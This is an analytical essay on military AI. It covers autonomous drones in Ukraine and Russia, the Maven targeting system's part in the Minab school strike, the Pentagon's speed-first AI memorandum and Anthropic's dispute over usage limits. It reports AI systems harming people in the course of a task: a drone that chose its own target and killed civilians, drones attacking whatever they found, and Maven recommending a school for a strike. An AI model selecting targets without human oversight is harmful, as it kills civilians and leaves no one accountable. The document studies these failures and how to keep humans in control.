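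But fielding drones early also gives the enemy a chance to copy them, a risk missing from the table. The enemy recovers drones that fail to explode, and CSIS says either side can copy the other's hardware within weeks. Ukrainian companies therefore encrypt their software, and one widely used system won't lock on to a target until the pilot enters a code.

Many drones in Ukraine now trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't block, so a pilot can stay in control to the end. In a recent Pentagon competition, a Ukrainian fiber-optic model scored 99.3 out of 100 and beat every American entry. The cable doesn't make an ordinary pilot skillful, so it doesn't entirely replace automated guidance. But it weakens the claim that jamming forces an army to hand control to software.

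### What Russia was doing

Russia was fielding similar drones. According to War on the Rocks, the developers of a Russian model called Ovod claimed an accuracy of up to 90% in 2023, and AI-guided Russian FPV drones were appearing at the front by early 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025, describes limited AI features in new drones as a step toward something more ambitious. Some Russian drones carry a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the minicomputer is not sold in Russia but that buyers can get it through resale markets.

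Ukraine's AI drones are justified mainly by Russian jamming, not by Russia's AI drones. Guidance solves a problem that Russian jammers already cause, so the break-even point would be 21% even if Russia had no AI drones. In the timing rule, the benefit lost by waiting, b, is therefore enough to decide the matter without guessing what the rival will deploy next.

The case for further autonomy relies more on arguments about an arms race. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, warned that the country had less than two years to master AI drone warfare before autonomous weapons made the battlefield "totally ruthless." His warning is a forecast about an enemy's plans, which is a much less reliable basis for a decision than a count of drones lost to jamming.

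### When a drone misses in a city

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. It missed the propane tanks, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage but no antenna, so no pilot could have been steering it. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the software itself selected the tanks as its target, which it had been trained to recognize. Both this article and *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) rely on reporting by The New York Times.

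Several experts told the Times that the system was experimental. If so, Russia was testing it in a city. Its failure harmed residents, while Russia lost a cheap drone. "We simply stop using it" is a reasonable rule when the people who field a system also suffer most of the harm from its errors, but it doesn't help the people those errors have already killed.

A human pilot might not have spared anyone. A direct hit on propane tanks in a city could easily have killed people too, so the decision to attack the gas station may have mattered as much as the software's aim. Piloted drones also injure many civilians. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites data from a medical facility near Pokrovsk, where FPV attacks along highways reportedly caused 70% of injuries among Ukrainian soldiers and civilians.

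Guidance could make attacks near civilians less dangerous if a person has carefully chosen a legitimate target. At a 15% hit rate, drones miss nearly six times for every hit, and any of those misses might explode in the wrong place. At 70%, they miss less than once for every two hits. That benefit disappears if the software loses its target and locks on to a similar-looking vehicle nearby.

### When software chooses the target

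A pilot who locks on to a tank has usually looked at it first. A drone that searches for its own targets may examine every vehicle in an area, so the share of those vehicles that are military matters much more. Suppose the software detects 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military.

| Area searched | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision |
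|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Supply road | 20 | 200 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| Town | 5 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |

The software is equally good in all three places. An army that tested it only at the front would find almost no false alarms and might conclude that it was safe to use in a town. Even at the front, the numbers don't measure some important mistakes, since software that recognizes a soldier may fail to detect that the soldier is wounded, surrendering or on the army's own side.

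Ukraine may have tried such drones in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that ten quadcopters flew to an area near the eastern city of Bakhmut, switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told New Scientist, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the test and that the government has not confirmed it.

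The drones had no link to a pilot and sent no video. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), which is little to learn from ten attacks. If a drone had chased a decoy or attacked someone who was surrendering, there would probably have been no record of it. Cutting the link protects a drone from jamming but removes the video that would let its makers see and correct mistakes. One of the best arguments for fielding guided drones early is that their makers can learn from those mistakes, and it applies much less to drones that choose their own targets.

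Small Wars Journal points out that without video or operator logs, investigators would also struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that existing international law governs human decisions and does not cover these weapons. He wrote this the week before a Geneva conference where governments were due to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on them.

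### How much autonomy developers allow

Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. But officials said in 2026 that the government was discussing looser rules with defense companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Kokhanovskyy wants the ban changed. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step, Small Wars Journal reports.

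Other developers describe a more limited technology. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, known as "Jack," called it "task-level autonomy," meaning tracking, navigation and guidance in the final approach. His colleague "Walrus" said both sides could already build fully autonomous weapons but were not using them widely, and he expected that to change within 18 months (Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). In June 2026 pilots still flew most of the route by hand. A photo caption in the Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) says full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military.

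Several companies are working to make drones more autonomous. The Fourth Law told CSIS that guidance in the final approach is the first of five stages. The next is autonomous bombing, which lets the drone return, followed by software that finds targets, navigation without GPS, and automatic takeoff and landing. Eventually a pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map. ZIR, another Ukrainian company, wants its drones to find and attack targets inside a set zone without any communication. ZIR trained its software to recognize infantry, tanks and air defense systems, but also civilian cars and minivans, though identifying a vehicle doesn't show who is inside.

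A drone can move gradually from one kind of autonomy to the other. At first the pilot finds a target and the software follows it. Later the software suggests targets for the pilot to approve. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in the Radio Svoboda article *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Martyshchenko, 2026) said that the AI can spot a target a kilometer away and put a square around it when the pilot may not even see it. A pilot who approves that square is relying on the software, much as the officers who spent 20 seconds on a name relied on Lavender. Letting the drone attack without approval may then seem like a small change, especially if the pilot has approved nearly every suggestion so far.

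Letting a drone choose its own targets may also need no new hardware. Small Wars Journal notes that military rules assume a weapon stays much the same after an army buys it, but a software update can give a drone new abilities within a week. An army could require target selection to pass its own tests, as a new system would, even if it arrives as an update to a drone already in use, because a good hit rate against targets that pilots chose is weak evidence of how well the software would choose them.

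### Why the US military finds such drones hard to adopt

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, groups the obstacles to American use of autonomous drones under eight headings: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. The political obstacles include the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Several of the other obstacles show how much Ukraine's approach depends on conditions the United States doesn't have.

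A failed drone costs the Pentagon more than it costs Ukraine. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator program, which was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Even with a 70% hit rate, a Switchblade would cost about $143,000 per hit. The Switchblade had also not been tested enough against jamming, and it performed poorly in Ukraine.

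American commanders have also been slow to act on failures that soldiers could see. From 2014 the Army tried pairing Apache helicopters with an older drone, the Shadow. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the helicopters could handle, and some units left theirs behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the program going until 2025. Steckler, whose squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to raise problems. The approach of "we simply stop using it" works only if the people who buy the drones hear that soldiers have stopped using them.

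The United States can field simple systems faster. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

Steckler expects a major war to remove most of the obstacles, though not the technical limits or the shortage of factories. He doesn't want the Pentagon to remove them all in advance. He thinks Ukraine's quick testing suits cheap drones with human operators, but fully autonomous ones need more proof because people still outperform them and mistakes do more harm. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. In May of that year, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff and 80% to the budget of its operational testing office. Steckler recommends spending more on test sites and on teams that try to make the systems fail, partly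 because soldiers who don't trust a drone will leave it behind.

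## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

The Pentagon has been slow to adopt self-guiding drones, but by 2026 every American military service was using an AI system called Maven to help find and choose targets. Commanders relied on it when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, an American strike destroyed an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still listed the building as part of a naval base.

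### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The software picked out objects of interest in the footage so that analysts could go straight to them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a satellite company executive's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, then became the main contractor.

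The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted communications and other data on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version. Object-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user can select it, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order a strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

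Palantir connected Maven to Anthropic's language model, Claude, in late 2024. Analysts can ask Claude questions in ordinary language, have it summarize documents, or use it to look for patterns in thousands of detections from the object-recognition software. An unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from object recognition.

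Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. The two descriptions may differ little in practice, because a ranked list of points of interest becomes a target list if officers start approving strikes from the top.

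### Accuracy and speed

In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites these figures and also a Ukrainian drone developer, who said automatic targeting caught less than half of real targets because the enemy camouflages them. CSIS reports that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024, so the Pentagon's figures are out of date.

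A 60% success rate can be good enough if people check the results. Suppose the software labels 100 objects and gets 60 right. An analyst then checks every label and judges 84% of them correctly. If the analyst and the software tend to make different mistakes, the analyst will approve about 50 of the correct labels and 6 of the wrong ones, so 89% of the approved labels will be right. If the analyst approves everything without looking, only 60% will be right.

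Maven's main attraction is speed. One officer reported getting through 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous, but the assessment it quotes compares performance and staff numbers and gives no error rates. Moving data by hand was slow, and much of it probably wasted skilled people's time. But it also meant that more people handled each target and might notice something wrong.

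### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the school gained a sports field and brightly painted walls. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

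An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

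Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting its entry. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the list for years after the analyst's warning. It may have stayed there partly because reviewers kept consulting the same old information, so repeating the review added little.

### The last chances to catch the mistake

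The base was a fixed site, so planners would have chosen it in advance. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers usually look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If anything seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab.

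Commanders could also order *target vetting*, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

CNN's sources said the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained repeated warnings about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) quotes the messages as saying that the information "needed to be re-vetted." Senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency," because they did not want to delay the target lists significantly.

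The Pentagon had also dismissed most of the people whose job was to protect civilians. It had hired about 166 of them after 2022, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). Under Hegseth, it cut this staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. The figures for these cuts come from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes that investigation. No civilian-harm specialist examined the Minab site before the strike.

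The cuts stopped work on updating the military's no-strike lists, which name protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian protection office in 2024, told the Associated Press (2026) that colleagues knew the lists were out of date when he worked there. The problem therefore predated the cuts, which removed people who were trying to fix it.

Some users also saw Maven as a safeguard. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven included the school site in its recommended targets for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. They expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. With Maven's help, they were preparing target lists in minutes, a task that had taken hours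 in earlier wars.

Albergotti's account of a list compiled over decades is compatible with Bloomberg's account of a Maven recommendation. The false entry probably came from the old list, and Maven then helped select it for attack.

### The strike and the number of dead

News that bombs were falling on Tehran reached the school at about 9:40 a.m., when hundreds of pupils were probably inside. Teachers began phoning parents to collect their children. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and offered a ride to two young relatives, who said their own father was coming. About ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles had hit the school. Other munitions struck the neighboring base.

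Airwars, a research group that tracks civilian deaths, produced the most carefully documented count. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 school staff and five parents. It estimates that 157 to 168 people died and 95 to 111 were injured. The UN mission also reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children.

Other counts are higher. In March, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 deaths, while Iranian officials told The New York Times that there were at least 175. Reports of Iranian state media's count also conflict. The Associated Press gives it as 168 deaths in total, but CNN and The New Arab give it as 168 children plus 14 adults. Restrictions on journalists inside Iran and the condition of the bodies make these differences hard to resolve.

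### Human error or reliance on AI?

In March, the first officials to discuss the inquiry blamed people for the mistake. They told The New York Times that Central Command had prepared the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data and that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI might have prevented the mistake, since even a search of Iranian business listings would have found the school.

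An earlier strike, caused by old data and misplaced trust without any AI, gives this view some support. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the resulting American airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's staff was spread too thin.

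By September, officials involved in the inquiry were also citing overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The title of Erfan's article, in which the Pentagon blames AI, overstates the findings the article describes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the strike. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, which would not rule out overreliance on AI.

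Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Palantir has a reasonable case about the data, because the false entry came from the government. But if Palantir did not think Maven was meant to catch bad intelligence, and some users thought it was, then nobody was reliably checking for it. The military should have decided who was responsible for those checks before the war.

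The September account probably deserves more weight on how Central Command worked, since the officials in March described preliminary findings less than two weeks after the strike. Still, the sources are anonymous, and people in a command under investigation may prefer to blame software. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how much Maven contributed compared with commanders' decision to bypass the warnings.

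Crootof argues that the Pentagon's decision-making process was mainly at fault, and that AI lets bad data produce bad results faster and on a larger scale. This explains the evidence better than blaming either Maven or the analysts alone. The database would still have been wrong without Maven, but CSIS says American forces hit ten times as many targets in the first 24 hours as they could have before Maven. With about 100 targets instead of more than 1,000, planners might have postponed this one or examined it more closely.

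### How a faster pace lets more errors through

People usually judge a targeting system by its error rate after human review. That rate applies only while the review continues at the same standard.

Suppose 5% of the targets a system proposes are wrong. A team of reviewers can properly check 500 targets a day, and a proper check catches 80% of the wrong ones. The table shows what happens when the system starts proposing 1,000 a day.

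| Targets proposed per day | Human review | Wrong targets proposed | Caught | Struck by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Proper check of every target | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 1,000 | Twice as many reviewers, same checks | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Same reviewers, half the targets unchecked | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 1,000 | Same reviewers, hurried checks that catch half the errors | 50 | 25 | 25 |

With the same reviewers, doubling the pace raises the number of mistaken strikes from 5 to 25 or 30, even though the software is just as accurate. An official who knew only that about 1% of strikes had been mistakes would expect about 10 at the higher pace.

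The extra targets are also less worthwhile than the original ones. At 500 a day, the military hits 475 correct targets and makes 5 mistakes, so the strikes are worthwhile unless a mistake does more than 95 times as much harm as a correct strike does good. If the next 500 go unchecked, they add another 475 correct strikes but 25 mistakes, and their break-even ratio is only 19. A commander who looks only at the average over all the strikes will approve too many of the extra ones. If planners put the most valuable targets first, the extra strikes also bring less military benefit and are even harder to justify.

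Reviewers who can't check every target should check the riskiest ones first, such as those based on old intelligence or located close to civilian buildings. If the 500 they checked contained 40 of the 50 errors, they would catch 32 and leave 18, instead of 30. The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed could have been used to choose which targets to check first.

The number of errors in Iran is unknown. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. They struck about three times that many on the first day, so the demand for review was probably greatest at the start, when some of the targets had been on the list for years. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 wrong targets.

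### Could the strike have waited?

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped American leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react." Speed can be decisive against a missile launcher that may fire or drive away within minutes. Attacking many fixed sites at once, before soldiers leave them and air defenses are fully alert, can also make sense.

But the building in Minab could not move, and the United States chose when to start the war. It could have checked fixed targets beforehand, although the order for a large assault reportedly came only in the last days of February. As in Gaza, the enemy was not about to deploy a similar system, so the case for haste depended on the military benefit that would have been lost by waiting.

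Commanders could have made the check without postponing the whole campaign. An extra hour on each of 1,000 targets would have taken about 84 people working one 12-hour shift. According to The New York Times, the two agencies that supply target intelligence and satellite images have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at American commands. Many would have had other urgent work, but checking only the targets with old intelligence would have taken fewer people.

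Suppose 100 fixed targets carried warnings about old data, one of them was actually civilian, and a mistaken strike would kill 30 people. Leaving all 100 off the first day's list until someone had checked them would save 30 lives if the check found the mistake. Commanders would be right to skip the check only if they expected the delay to do more harm than that, which is possible for missile launchers ready to fire on American troops but much less likely for most buildings on a naval base.

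More careful targeting may not reduce military success. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed civilians less often, more of them succeeded. Better intelligence could explain both changes, so this does not prove that additional checks cause success, but it does count against the idea that every check on a target helps the enemy.

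Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the United States had failed in its legal duty to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

### Learning from the mistake

President Trump at first blamed Iran. An early intelligence assessment had suggested the missile was Iranian, but officials dismissed it almost immediately, according to Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible.

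A third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had still not begun by early July. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. They also said that Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators had learned from interviews. A US official, however, said that the separate inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and was taking time because the failures went back years.

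Whatever the reason, the restrictions made it harder for the military to learn from its error while still fighting. Commanders choosing new targets could have used the findings to look for other buildings with the same kind of faulty record. A planner who approves a missile strike hundreds of kilometers away depends on someone else to report what it hit, whereas a drone unit in Ukraine sees most of its own failures.

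The officer leading the inquiry submitted a report to Central Command in April. In October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold it until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

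### Using AI to check the targets

The strike did not slow the Pentagon's adoption of Maven. On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg announced that Maven would become a permanent program with its own place in the budget. This was consistent with the Pentagon's January AI strategy, which treated delay as the greater risk.

Some of the changes since then directly address the mistake at Minab. Palantir has added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Some targeting experts also want software to automatically check target lists against public services such as Google Maps.

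Software suits this task because it can compare 1,000 addresses with a public map far faster than a team of analysts, and it does not get tired. In the earlier example, reviewers could check only half of the 1,000 proposed targets, and 30 were struck by mistake. If an automated check first removed half of the errors from the whole list, and reviewers caught the same share of the rest as before, 15 mistakes would remain. If commanders instead used the new tool as a reason to stop human review, 25 would remain.

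Automated checks also produce false alarms. If the tool wrongly flagged 10% of the 950 correct targets, someone would have to examine 95 of them before commanders could safely strike. Under pressure to deliver a list, staff might start dismissing the flags without reading them. That would repeat what reportedly happened in February, when commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting software.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval could give humans more control if the software held back each flagged target until a named reviewer had examined recent evidence and recorded why the strike should go ahead. The number of targets struck each day would then depend partly on how many reviewers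 the military employed.

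## The Pentagon's rule that delay is the greater risk

Seven weeks before the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told American military leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He wrote this in a six-page strategy memorandum, dated 9 January, from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. *Alignment* usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. An imperfectly aligned system might invent facts, refuse a proper order or carry out an instruction in a way nobody wanted. Hegseth did not define the term or say which uses of AI he had in mind.

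### How the memorandum rewards speed

Under the memorandum, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how quickly seven leading projects deploy their systems and report the results to the deputy secretary every month. The office also ranks a longer list of projects by speed and impact. Which projects keep their funding will depend largely on figures for how much people use each system and how much it helps military missions. A careful measure of military impact would subtract the harm from mistakes, but Hegseth did not ask for error rates, and usage is far easier to count. A project leader who spends two months fixing a dangerous fault will look slow in the monthly report, which will not include the accident that the delay prevented.

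New AI models are supposed to reach military users within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers because models were improving quickly and he thought troops should not have to use old ones. But replacing a model makes the evidence about its failure rate out of date. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit described below, explains that Anthropic can't update its Claude models like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

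Thirty days may be long enough to test an office assistant. If testers find no serious failure in 300 representative tasks, they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tasks without a serious failure, or 1,000 a day for 30 days. Someone would also have to judge whether each result was right.

Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of possible barriers includes testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and permission to run software on military networks. Many rules in these areas probably waste time, but a testing rule is meant to hold back systems that aren't ready, so the length of the delay doesn't show whether the military needs the rule.

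The Pentagon also ordered that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services include terms allowing "any lawful use," so that suppliers could not forbid particular military applications. It ordered funding reviews for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which gives commanders a reason to use AI whether or not it works well.

### What the claim leaves out

In terms of the timing rule, Hegseth in effect told his staff to assume that the loss from delay, hL + b, is larger than the harm that waiting would prevent, (d − d′)D.

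The public memorandum contains no estimates of these six quantities. Hegseth called military AI a race but did not say how likely a rival was to deploy any particular system first (h) or what the United States would then lose (L). He said AI would make troops more lethal and efficient but did not estimate the benefit (b). The phrase "imperfect alignment" covers the chance of failure now (d), the chance after more work (d′) and the harm from a failure (D). A classified annex on further projects might include some estimates.

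The claim needs fewer numbers if nobody knows how to make a system better aligned within the next year, because d and d′ are then equal and waiting prevents no harm. An army that insisted on perfect alignment might then wait forever. But the army must still decide whether to field the system at all, since this argument is only about timing.

Hegseth also told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war." Having a system immediately is more useful in war, so officials who assume a war in peacetime will overestimate the harm of waiting. A war followed within two months, and a system still in testing at the end of February would have missed the war's first day. But the United States chose when the war began, which a country expecting an attack can't do.

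### One sentence for office software and weapons

The seven projects include Enterprise Agents, which automates office work, and GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give all three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years." Swarm Forge develops new ways of using AI in combat, and Agent Network uses AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution," meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

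A failure would do much more harm in some of these uses than in others. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the Pentagon can either field each system now or test it for three more months.

| Use | Chance of serious failure now | Chance after testing | Cost of failure | Harm prevented by waiting | Cost of delay (hL + b) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 30% | 20% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Field now |
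| Planning aid whose output staff check | 10% | 6% | 50 | 2 | 3 | Field now |
| Weapon that chooses its own targets | 5% | 2% | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | Wait |

Waiting is right for the weapon because a failure would be so harmful, even though the weapon is the least likely of the three systems to fail and delaying it causes 20 times as much loss as delaying the office assistant. The right choice for the planning aid depends on whether staff check its output. If they stopped and the loss from a failure rose to 200, waiting would be better because it would prevent a loss of 8.

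Hegseth's claim could also be true of the Pentagon's AI projects taken together. Suppose there are 100 office assistants, 20 planning aids and one such weapon. Delaying them all would cause 120 units of harm, while fielding them all immediately would cause 80 units that delay would have prevented. Speed is therefore the better policy if one rule must cover every project. But fielding everything except the weapon would cause only 60 units, including the harm from delaying the weapon, so a rule that is right on average can still be wrong for the most dangerous system it covers.

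### The Navy's version

The Navy Department later made the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Its main measure is "Mean Time to Effect," the average time between capturing new data and responding to it. A shorter time helps only if the response is right, but a crew that fires at the wrong ship within a minute would score better than one that takes five minutes to identify its target correctly.

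The Navy wants to run language models and AI agents on warships and with Marine units, even when jamming cuts their communications. That makes the systems more useful in a war but their faults harder to deal with. A crew without a link can't ask an expert ashore about a strange result, receive a corrected model, or warn other ships about the problem until the link returns.

An "AI War Council" would approve, in advance, wartime changes to the rules on data sharing, classification and deployment. Doing this in peacetime lets officials argue about each change without an attack under way, but they may approve a change before they know how well the affected system performs. They could address this risk by making approval depend on a test result.

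One of the Navy's AI programs reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. If officers then spent ten hours checking the plan, the whole task would still take about one-sixteenth of the original time. When a tool saves this much work, the Navy can usually check its output carefully and still finish much sooner than before.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use had already started a dispute with Anthropic, which makes Claude. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn, while discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions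 but kept those two.

In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon by email that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behaved and failed. He made the argument public on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He meant weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make its systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

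Amodei's claim was therefore about timing. He thought the chance of failure was still too high and that more research could lower it. His objection to mass surveillance, by contrast, rested mainly on civil liberties and would remain even if the software made no mistakes.

Anthropic's warning is more credible because the company knows its own models well and risked a large contract by saying they were not good enough. But Amodei's public statement contains no error rate and no test a model would have to pass before he would lift the limit. The warning also covers only frontier systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, so it doesn't show that the small image-recognition programs on Ukrainian drones are too unreliable for a narrower task.

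### Why the Pentagon objected

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His objection has some force, because in a democracy elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how to fight wars, and voters can't remove a company's executives. A vendor that controls access to a critical technology can also create an operational risk without intending sabotage, according to a legal brief described in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*.

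The Pentagon also worried about what would happen in an emergency. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission for an exception. Such a call could take too long during an attack. It might also be unclear what counted as fully autonomous. Lawyers could argue, for example, about a system like Patriot's automatic mode if it used Claude.

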